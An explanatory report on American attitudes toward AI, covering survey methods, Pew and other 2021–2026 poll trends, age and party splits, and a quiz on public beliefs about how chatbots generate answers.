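# What Americans think of AI: negative attitudes, beliefs about its energy and water use, and where they come from

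## Basic facts about opinion surveys, chatbots and data centers

Americans use artificial intelligence (AI) more each year and like it less. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

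People who use a product more but like it less may have learned something true about it, picked up false beliefs, or come to dislike it for reasons that have little to do with facts. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how surveys work and what a chatbot does.

In this report, "the public" means the general adult population, most of whom know AI from using it or from the news, rather than the people who build or study it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that most opinion research on AI studies the same group. A sample of all adults will include some software engineers, but too few to change a national percentage much.

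### How pollsters find their respondents

A probability-based survey starts from a list that covers nearly everyone and picks from it at random. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, runs a panel of this kind. Park (2026) explains in *Methodology* that Pew draws addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter with a small payment and invites the adult with the next birthday. People cannot volunteer for the panel. Quinnipiac also runs probability-based surveys, but its interviewers call random landline and cell phone numbers.

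In an opt-in survey, people sign themselves up, usually through an online advertisement or an email list, and earn a small reward for each questionnaire. Opt-in surveys are cheaper than surveys that use probability samples, and they are the main kind used to study opinions about AI. Of the 112 opinion studies from 2014 to 2023 whose sampling method Dreksler and colleagues knew, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match them to the population.

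Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves them out of its comparison of AI surveys and gives an example in an endnote. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth", compared with 3% on Pew's random panel. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* explains that Pew had copied the question exactly, so the wording did not cause the difference. On Pew's panel, the figure was also 3% in every other age group, so the apparent gap between young and old disappeared.

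Pew attributes such errors to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward and tend to answer yes to every question. Many claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because this gets them past screening questions. In an earlier experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a test of four similar trap questions on an opt-in sample of 11,114 people. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments from a federal railroad agency that closed in 1920. Overall, 18% failed at least one of the four questions.

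Removing those people only reduced the share of respondents who had given an irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written answer to an open-ended question from 12% to 7%. Matching respondents to voter records made the data slightly worse, mainly because it excluded honest people who had declined to give a name and address.

Some opt-in polls are useful. Sides (2024) points out in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that opt-in polls came closer than probability-based ones in the 2020 presidential election. Pew accepts that the two methods can give similar results for the opinion of all adults on a familiar subject. However, its *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that the average error of three opt-in samples was about twice that of three probability-based panels. Opt-in polls are least reliable for rare opinions and small groups.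 An opt-in poll finding that most adults worry about AI is therefore probably not far off, but one finding that 15% of young adults hold some strange belief about chatbots could be measuring little more than careless clicking.

### What a margin of error covers

Random selection lets a pollster calculate how far a sample is likely to stray from the whole population by chance. A margin of plus or minus 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level means that, if the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the margin is

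1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when half of respondents give a particular answer. In that case, it is 3 points for a sample of 1,067 people and about 8 points for a sample of 160. Figures for a subgroup, such as adults under 30, are much less precise than national ones because they come from fewer people.

The margin of error in real surveys is a little wider than the formula gives. Some groups answer less often than others, so pollsters give their answers extra weight, and this weighting widens the margin. For Quinnipiac's 1,397 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 2.6 points, but the published margin, which accounts for weighting, is 3.3.

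The margin of error for a change between two polls is wider still, because chance can push each poll in a different direction. If Quinnipiac's 2025 poll had the same margin as its 2026 one, the margin for the change between them is about 4.7 points (the square root of 3.3² + 3.3²). The 11-point rise in people expecting harm is well above that, though a 3-point rise would have been within it. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises looking for a trend across several polls before believing in a small shift.

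The margin of sampling error measures only the error that comes from chance in who is selected. In Pew's October 2026 survey, 88% of the panel members whom Pew contacted took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had ignored the first letter, refused to join or dropped out. Weighting corrects for differences that the pollster can measure, such as age and education. It cannot fully correct for a dislike of technology, and nearly all of Pew's respondents answered online. If people who dislike technology are also less willing to join an online panel, the panel will make AI look somewhat more popular than it is. For an opt-in sample, a margin of sampling error has no basis, because nobody selected the respondents at random. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American pollsters' professional association, which calls such a margin "misleading".

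### How the question shapes the answer

Pollsters must decide whether to offer a middle answer. When Pew asked in June 2026 whether AI made people more concerned or more excited, 37% chose "equally concerned and excited" and only 9% were mainly excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer to its question about harm and good, and 34% chose good. Some of the gap between 9% and 34% comes from whether a middle answer was offered, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

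Kalton and Schuman, in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, reviewed experiments that offered a middle option to only some respondents. Offering it raised the neutral share by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series and by 15 to 49 in another. In the first series, the extra neutral answers came proportionally from both sides, so the balance of opinion stayed the same. In two of three comparable experiments from the second series, the balance changed. The share of people who are positive about AI is therefore hard to compare between polls with different answer options, and the ratio of negative to positive answers may not be comparable either.

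Leaving the middle group out of a summary is also misleading. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but the largest group, 43%, thought the risks and benefits were equal.

A leading question pushes people toward one answer, often by mentioning only one side. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Only 43% favored it when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties." Neither number is the true level of support, because the two questions were different. Message tests have this problem by design, because the pollster presents an argument or a fact about AI and then asks whether it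 makes people more or less supportive.

Asking people whether they agree with a statement also distorts results, because some people agree with almost anything. In one experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When the researchers reversed the statement, only 43.2% disagreed with it, although the two answers express the same opinion. The same problem can affect any poll that measures a belief about AI by asking people whether they agree with it.

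### Attitudes, beliefs and causes

An attitude is how favorably or unfavorably a person regards AI, so it cannot be true or false. A misconception is a factual belief that the evidence contradicts, such as the belief that data centers use half of the country's electricity. Enthusiasts and critics of AI can both hold misconceptions. Evidence can make a prediction, such as that AI will reduce the number of jobs, more or less likely, but nobody can yet know whether it is right.

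People who answer a survey question incorrectly may be guessing rather than expressing a misconception. When researchers asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of respondents gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as a choice, 10% or fewer did. People probably also guess when asked how AI works, particularly if "not sure" isn't an option.

If a survey finds that people who believe AI wastes electricity also like it less, the belief may have caused the dislike. But people who already dislike AI may be readier to accept bad news about it, or a third factor, such as politics or the news they follow, may produce both. The same uncertainty applies to Quinnipiac's finding that 50% of people who feel they know a great deal about AI are very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who feel they know hardly anything. Learning about AI may make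 people worry, or worry may make them read about it. Party may also account for part of the pattern, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to claim a great deal of knowledge (15% against 9%) and to be very concerned (49% against 28%). People who feel they know a great deal about AI may also be wrong about it.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups, show one a fact or an argument and the other something else or nothing, and then ask both the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond the margin of error can be attributed to what they were shown.

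### What happens when someone sends a chatbot a query

A query is one message to a chatbot plus the reply. The user's phone or computer does very little of the computing. It sends the message over the internet to a data center, a building full of computers that run AI and other online services.

There, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into numbers. These go into a large language model (LLM), which consists of more numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and rules for combining them. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has a very high probability and "banana" almost none. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one. A 300-word reply takes around 400 rounds. Many chatbots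 can also search the web and add what they find to the text before the model continues, and some models produce pages of intermediate working before the answer, which takes many more rounds.

Specialized chips do this arithmetic, and each can draw 700 watts or more. A chip usually works on many people's queries at once, so one query accounts for only a small part of that power. Almost all of the electricity ends up as heat, which the data center has to remove. Some data centers evaporate water to do this, much as sweat cools skin. Others use outside air or refrigeration, which needs little or no water but can need more electricity.

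Training is a separate, earlier process. To train an LLM, a company runs vast amounts of text through it, has it predict each next token, and adjusts its numbers slightly after each batch to improve later predictions. Further rounds of training turn the result into a useful assistant. Training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Answering people's questions afterward does not change the model's numbers.

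An estimate of energy per query may or may not include a share of the energy used to train the model. For example, with invented figures, if training used 50 million kilowatt-hours and the model then answered 500 billion queries, the share would be 0.1 watt-hours per query. If it answered only 50 billion, the share would be 1 watt-hour.

### Units of energy and water

Watts measure how fast a device uses energy, and watt-hours (Wh) measure how much it uses. A 10-watt LED bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills, is a thousand watt-hours, or about what a 1,000-watt space heater uses in an hour. Confusing watt-hours with kilowatt-hours makes a figure wrong by a factor of a thousand.

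Figures for water use can measure either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part that does not return to its source, for example because it evaporates. A power plant that pumps river water through its pipes and sends it back warmer may withdraw a lot of water but consume little of it.

On-site water is the water that a data center itself uses, chiefly for cooling. Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat, which is what a one-kilowatt space heater gives off in an hour. Off-site water is the water used by the power plants that supply the data center. Home appliances have off-site water use too. A refrigerator that runs on one kilowatt-hour a day accounts for two to three liters of evaporated water a day if the electricity comes from a typical coal or nuclear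 plant with cooling towers, less if it comes from gas, and almost none if it comes from wind or solar panels. A data center that replaces evaporative cooling with refrigeration can cut its on-site water use to nearly nothing, but its off-site use goes up because refrigeration takes more electricity.

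## Pew's question on concern and excitement about AI, 2021 to 2026

The Pew Research Center has put one question about AI to its random panel every year since 2021. It asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and offers three answers: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of all six surveys, in percent:

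| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| Dec. 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July 31–Aug. 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| Aug. 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the 2025 survey had a similar margin, the margin for the change between the two surveys is about 2.5 points, so the two-point rise since 2025 may be chance. Excitement has halved from 18% in 2021.

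In 2023, the share of people with evenly mixed feelings fell by 10 points and the excited share fell by 5. These are net changes, so the number of people who changed their minds could be larger.

The big jump in concern came between two surveys with the same wording. Pew began interviewing some panel members by telephone after June 2024, too late to have affected the jump. The 2021 question was slightly different. It first described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks, such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about those programs. Concern hardly changed when Pew dropped this description in 2022, though the description may have made people a little less worried in 2021 because speech recognition may sound tamer than "artificial intelligence" alone.

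### What the timing can explain

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most Americans had not yet tried it. Before Pew asked again, chatbots became front-page news and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May many leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood's writers went on strike that month, partly over AI.

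The 2023 jump in concern fits any explanation that starts with the arrival of chatbots and the news coverage that followed. The nationwide fight over data centers and most of the predictions of mass job losses by company leaders came after concern had leveled off, so they cannot have caused the jump.

Bad experiences with chatbots are also unlikely to have caused the rise. Only 18% of adults said in 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues. For those users alone to account for the 14-point rise, more than three-quarters of them would have had to move into the concerned group. Most of the newly concerned probably formed their opinion from the news, from films, or from other people.

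Pew has no surveys from between December 2022 and the end of July 2023, so its series cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the open letter, the strike or anything else in those months. Later events may also have affected opinion even though the national figure stayed flat after 2023. Worries about jobs or electricity could have replaced the initial alarm as it faded. Some groups could also have become more worried while others calmed down, and something like this happened with younger and older adults.

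### Other surveys from 2026

Roser compared the Pew question with four other probability-based surveys from 2026, all worded differently, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The table gives percentages for Pew and three of the others. It omits the fifth survey, for which the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,320 adults in June and July.

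| Survey | Choice offered | Adults surveyed | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 3,488 | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | More harm or more good | 3,270 | Nearly 40 | About half | 9 |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 1,397 | 55 | Not offered | 34 |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October | Bad or good for society | 2,545 | 57 | Not offered | 42 |

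The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, and much of that variation comes from whether the poll offered a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac are the most comparable pair because both asked about harm and good. In the poll without a middle answer, the negative share was about 16 points higher and the positive share 25 points higher. Pew and Ipsos differ by 5 points on the negative share but by 33 on the positive share.

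If Pew's middle group had the same balance of opinion as everyone else, forcing its members to choose would raise the positive share to only about 15%. The higher figures from Quinnipiac and Ipsos suggest that people with mixed feelings tend to choose the favorable answer. But some of the difference must come from the questions, because people can be concerned about something without thinking it is bad. For example, a parent can be more concerned than excited about a teenager learning to drive and still think it is a good thing.

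Pew's figures show more than five negative answers for each positive one, while Ipsos's show about four for every three. So more Americans are negative about AI than positive. Whether a majority is negative depends on the question, since the largest group in the Gallup survey chose the middle answer.

Americans are also less negative about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues report that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. The Ipsos poll shows the same pattern. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 50% called AI good for them personally and 49% called it bad.

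### Speed and limits

Opinion is more lopsided on the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Pew's February survey found nearly the same majority, 63%, although it also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Offering that answer seems to have reduced the other two shares, to 19% for the right pace and 2% for too slow, with little effect on the majority.

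People can think AI is moving too fast and still want it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. CBS usually polls through YouGov, an opt-in panel, but that should make little difference for such a broad question.

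Attitudes also vary with the task. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI doing administrative work and some medical tasks if a human reviewed the results. They were most receptive to AI translating for patients and least receptive to it deciding insurance claims. In the same June survey, only 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, so people can be concerned about AI in general without rejecting every use of it.

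### Changes during 2026

Several measures became more negative in 2026, while responses to Pew's main question barely changed. Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm than good from AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose to nearly 40% from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. Pew's series shows no comparable improvement in those two years.

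Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults also found that opinion of AI had worsened. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on K-12 education over the next 20 years rose sharply, as did the share expecting it to harm the environment. Young adults drove both increases. With a sample this large, the margin of error for all adults is below two points, so a sharp rise in the national figure is unlikely to be due to chance.

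One likely reason for the discrepancy is that Pew's question about concern and excitement has only three answers. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is deeply worried now would give the same answer both times, so the question measures movement between answers but not growing worry among people who were already more concerned. Questions about particular effects can measure some of that change. For example, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

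This second shift needs its own explanation. Company leaders' warnings about jobs and the disputes over data centers came too late to explain the 2023 jump, but they fit the timing of the 2026 changes. More powerful AI systems also fit that timing, and they make the same predictions more believable.

### Age, party and use of chatbots

Young adults' views have changed the most. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 42% in 2023. The national figure was 52% in both years. Under-30s make up about a fifth of American adults, so their 13-point rise alone would have added nearly three points to that figure, and concern among people aged 30 and over must have fallen by roughly three points to offset it. Young adults therefore went from being clearly less concerned than older adults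 in 2023 to slightly more concerned in 2026.

Other surveys also found that younger adults were more negative about AI's effect on society. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those 40 and older. In Pew's February survey, 48% of under-30s expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people 50 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) adds that older adults were more often unsure, which explains some of the gap in that survey but cannot explain the gap in the Ipsos poll, where nearly everyone picked a side.

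Young Americans are the heaviest users of AI, but using it has evidently not been enough to make them like it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and over. A Gallup survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, reported by Higher Ed Dive, gives some idea of what bothers them. In early 2026, 51% used AI every week, only 4 points more than a year before. The share who agreed that AI tools could help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%, and the share who thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits rose from 37% to 48%.

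This doesn't mean that using a chatbot puts people off AI. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users reported a benefit. Few people thought chatbots had affected their happiness or relationships, for better or worse. A student can find a chatbot useful for an essay and still expect AI to make it harder to find a job after graduation.

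Comparing age groups also does not show whether people who use AI like it more than non-users of the same age. Even if they do, use may not be the cause, since people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid chatbots. Nationally, use rose steeply between 2024 and 2026 and attitudes did not improve, so any favorable effect of use was not large enough to outweigh all other influences.

The parties differ less on AI than on many political questions. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party were more excited than concerned. The parties differed more on the Ipsos question, which forced a choice. In that poll, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, while 51% of Republicans said it was good. Most Republicans (57%) also said AI was good for them personally,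 while most Democrats (55%) said it was bad for them.

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, published after concern jumped in 2023, also found that people with more education tended to be more positive about the effects of AI in many areas. This finding cannot show that ignorance makes people hostile to AI, because people with more education might know more about it but also have different jobs and incomes.

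### The reasons people give

Job loss is the most widely shared worry. In Pew's June survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. When Gallup and Bentley University asked about the next decade, nearly 80% expected fewer jobs and 6% expected more. In the Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities in every age, party and income group.

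Concerns about privacy and security are nearly as common, or more common, depending on the question. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought more use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought more secure. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any danger ABC News reports.

Many people also worry about what AI will do to human abilities. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of respondents, including 67% of those under 50, saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities*, from 2025, found that far more Americans expected AI to worsen than to improve people's abilities to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships.

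Democrats and Republicans differed more over inequality. Two-thirds of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase it, compared with 36% of Republicans. Answers hardly differed between income groups.

Answers to questions about human extinction vary widely with the wording. A third of adults in the Ipsos poll saw a high risk of it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, but that figure probably includes many people who would not call the risk high, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely.

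Lists like these show which dangers people recognize, but not why people dislike AI, because the dislike may have come first. The lists also include only the worries pollsters thought to ask about. Most of these worries are predictions, and few depend on a factual mistake about how AI works now, so better information about current systems would not necessarily remove them.

### Trust in companies and government

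Distrust may turn these worries into opposition, since a risk seems more tolerable when someone competent is dealing with it. In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

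The stable figure for companies hides a split between the parties. In percent, the shares with little or no confidence were:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

Joe Biden was president during the 2024 survey and Donald Trump during the 2026 one. People may trust regulation more when their own party is in charge, which would explain the reversal on government without any change in views of AI. Partisanship may also explain the smaller changes on companies, if Democrats have come to associate the AI industry with the Trump administration. Even under a Republican president, however, more than half of Republicans lacked confidence in both the government and the companies.

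People still want the government to act on AI despite their distrust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Politicians and companies often give these two goals as reasons for moving quickly.

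### The public and AI experts

People who work on AI have been much more positive about it than the public. In surveys from the second half of 2024, which Pew published in 2025, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On the question about daily life, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. The experts were also less likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (39%, compared with 64% of the public).

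The survey cannot show that this gap comes from a difference in knowledge. Pew found its experts among people who had presented or written papers for AI conferences. They know far more than the public about how the technology works, but this doesn't make them authorities on labor markets or education. They also chose careers in AI, and many earn a good living from it, so they would probably like it more than the public does even if both groups agreed on every fact.

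The experts trusted the government and companies on AI about as little as the public did. Just over half lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and a similar share lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

The comparison is now two years old, and the views of both the public and experts may have changed. The public has become more pessimistic about jobs. Some of the industry's most prominent figures have come closer to the public's view of the pace of development. Ortutay and Sanders note that by the time of the AP-NORC poll, leaders of companies that develop the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. A few company leaders do not represent AI researchers in general, but the 2024 figures are no longer a reliable guide to what experts think.

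### How strongly people feel

Most Americans do not hold extreme views of AI. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called it extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Another 40% thought it bad but not extremely so, and 40% thought it good but not extremely so. The negative side's 15-point lead therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two extreme groups.

Many people have no firm opinion. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a survey that asked people how they would feel on learning that AI had been involved in seven things, including a speech, a song, a painting and a news article. Reactions to all seven were more negative than positive, but many respondents did not lean either way. Such weakly held opinions can shift with events and with the wording of a question.

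A poll about AI alone also doesn't measure how much the subject matters to people compared with prices, health care or immigration. Someone can call AI bad for society and never think about it when voting. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, which is a stricter test, and through 2025 hardly anyone mentioned AI. AI has since become more prominent in politics, and data centers were an issue in several major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Neither party has gained much from this so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

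## A survey quiz on how chatbots produce their answers

Unlike most of the worries that pollsters record, how a chatbot produces its answers is a matter of fact, so a quiz can test what people believe about it. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-aligned think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research put four such questions to 2,301 American adults. Searchlight's own report dealt mainly with attitudes and regulation, but the institute released the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, used it to work out these results, in percent:

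| Question | Best answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86) | Play video games (5), control robots (5), manage spreadsheets (4) |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39) | Programmers wrote rules for writing (33), people typed in answers to millions of questions (23) |
| What happens when you ask a chatbot something? | It guesses which words should come next (28) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45), follows a script of prewritten responses (21), a human writes the answer (6) |
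| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up (51) | It creates images in its mind (21), it gets overwhelmed by too many questions (18) |

Searchlight's report only briefly mentions the question about what happens when someone asks a chatbot something. Its figures for the database and the script match Mishra's.

The four answers to that question add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not choose "not sure". If everyone had guessed, each answer would have got 25%. The best answer got only 28%, but people clearly were not all guessing, because 45% chose the database and 6% chose the human writer.

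The question about what chatbots do gives a rough idea of how many people answered carelessly. Its three wrong answers got almost equal shares, as random clicking would produce. If every wrong answer came from random clicking, about 19% of respondents clicked at random, adding nearly 5 points to each answer on every four-option question. Without them, the share choosing the human writer would fall to around 1% of the whole sample, and the share choosing the database to around 40%. So hardly anyone seems to believe that a person types the replies, but a large share of Americans seem to think the replies come from a database.

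### Regular users did no better

About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. The margin of error for a group of that size is about 5 points, so regular users could be slightly, but not much, better informed than everyone else.

Frequent users did better on the question about how AI learned to write. Their advantage may come from their age or education, since college graduates also did better and members of Gen Z were the most likely to answer correctly. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% against 49%). Mishra calls this surprising, but the margin of error for the difference is at least 6 points, so it may well be due to chance.

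These results are evidence that using chatbots doesn't correct misconceptions about how they produce answers. This isn't very surprising, since a reply looks the same on the screen whether the software composed it or copied it. People could learn from use how often chatbots are wrong, but only if they check the answers. Users and non-users also differ in other ways, so a stronger test would quiz the same people before and after they start using chatbots.

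### Is the answer key right?

Next-word prediction is the best of the four answers, but it is incomplete. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts "next-token prediction" as a description of the mechanism but argues that it misleads when people treat it as a full account of a chatbot. Companies also add software that can search the web, run programs or retrieve notes from earlier conversations. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

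GeneGPT does look things up in a database. A quiz-taker who had watched ChatGPT search the web before replying was partly right to choose "looking up the exact answer in a database."

A chatbot's model composes the reply even when it searches the web, so it is still wrong to think that the chatbot retrieves an exact, existing answer. The model can misread a page or mix it up with something else. Without a search, it relies on patterns from its training text, which are stored in compressed and imperfect form in the model's numerical parameters. Models sometimes reproduce famous passages word for word, but Lin notes that most replies recombine patterns from many sources. The same question can also get different answers because the software picks among several likely tokens.

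The question about learning has a similar problem. Reading huge amounts of text is the best answer, but later rounds of training also use example questions with good answers, many of them written by people, and people's ratings of the model's replies. The 23% who said that people typed in answers were describing a real stage of training. The script answer also has some basis, since companies write standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Some of the 72% who missed the best answer on the central question were therefore partly right.

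The hallucination question is partly a vocabulary test, because a person can know that AI can make things up without knowing the technical term. Mishra nevertheless concludes from it that half the public doesn't know this. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who did not use chatbots why they didn't. Not trusting chatbots to give accurate information was a major reason for 45% and a minor one for another 30%. Many people who would fail the hallucination question therefore probably know that chatbots make mistakes.

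### What people may trust too much

People who think a chatbot retrieves its answers from a database have little reason to check them. A legal database returns nothing when a case does not exist, but a language model can write a convincing citation for it. In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Many people now rely on chatbots for facts. In Pew's February survey, 86% of chatbot users had used them to search for information and 42% had asked them for medical advice. Among all adults, 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

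Mishra suggests that much of people's unwarranted trust in AI may come from the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database. This is plausible, but the quiz can't confirm it because Mishra did not compare the answers with how much people trusted chatbots. The closest evidence comes from a survey experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. It randomly assigned 604 American adults from an online panel to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model generates text.

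Everyone then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply said that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to accept the self-contradictory replies, so a short explanation can make people more alert to visible faults. False but consistent replies are harder to catch. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues build on found that people notice inconsistency more readily than error.

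If believing that chatbots look up their answers in a database affects people's attitudes, it should make them trust chatbots more, so it is a poor explanation for why so many Americans dislike AI. People who learn that chatbots compose their answers, and sometimes make them up, might well become more critical.

### Where the pictures come from

The evidence on where these beliefs come from is mostly indirect. The belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database most likely comes from search engines. People have spent decades typing questions into a box and getting back existing material, and chatbots have the same kind of box. Search companies have also put AI text on their results pages. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analyzed a month of browsing by 900 adults. Around six in ten visited a search page with an AI summary,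 but visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. Most of them therefore had more opportunity to see AI in a search engine than to read about how it works.

Lin also cites research in which chatbot users confused generating text with searching for it. The quiz results fit this explanation too. Regular users chose the database answer about as often as the whole sample did, so the belief probably comes from something that users and non-users have in common, and nearly everyone has used a search engine. But this is conjecture, because the survey did not ask people why they chose their answers. The script answer may come from older customer service bots, many of which did follow scripts, but that is also a guess.

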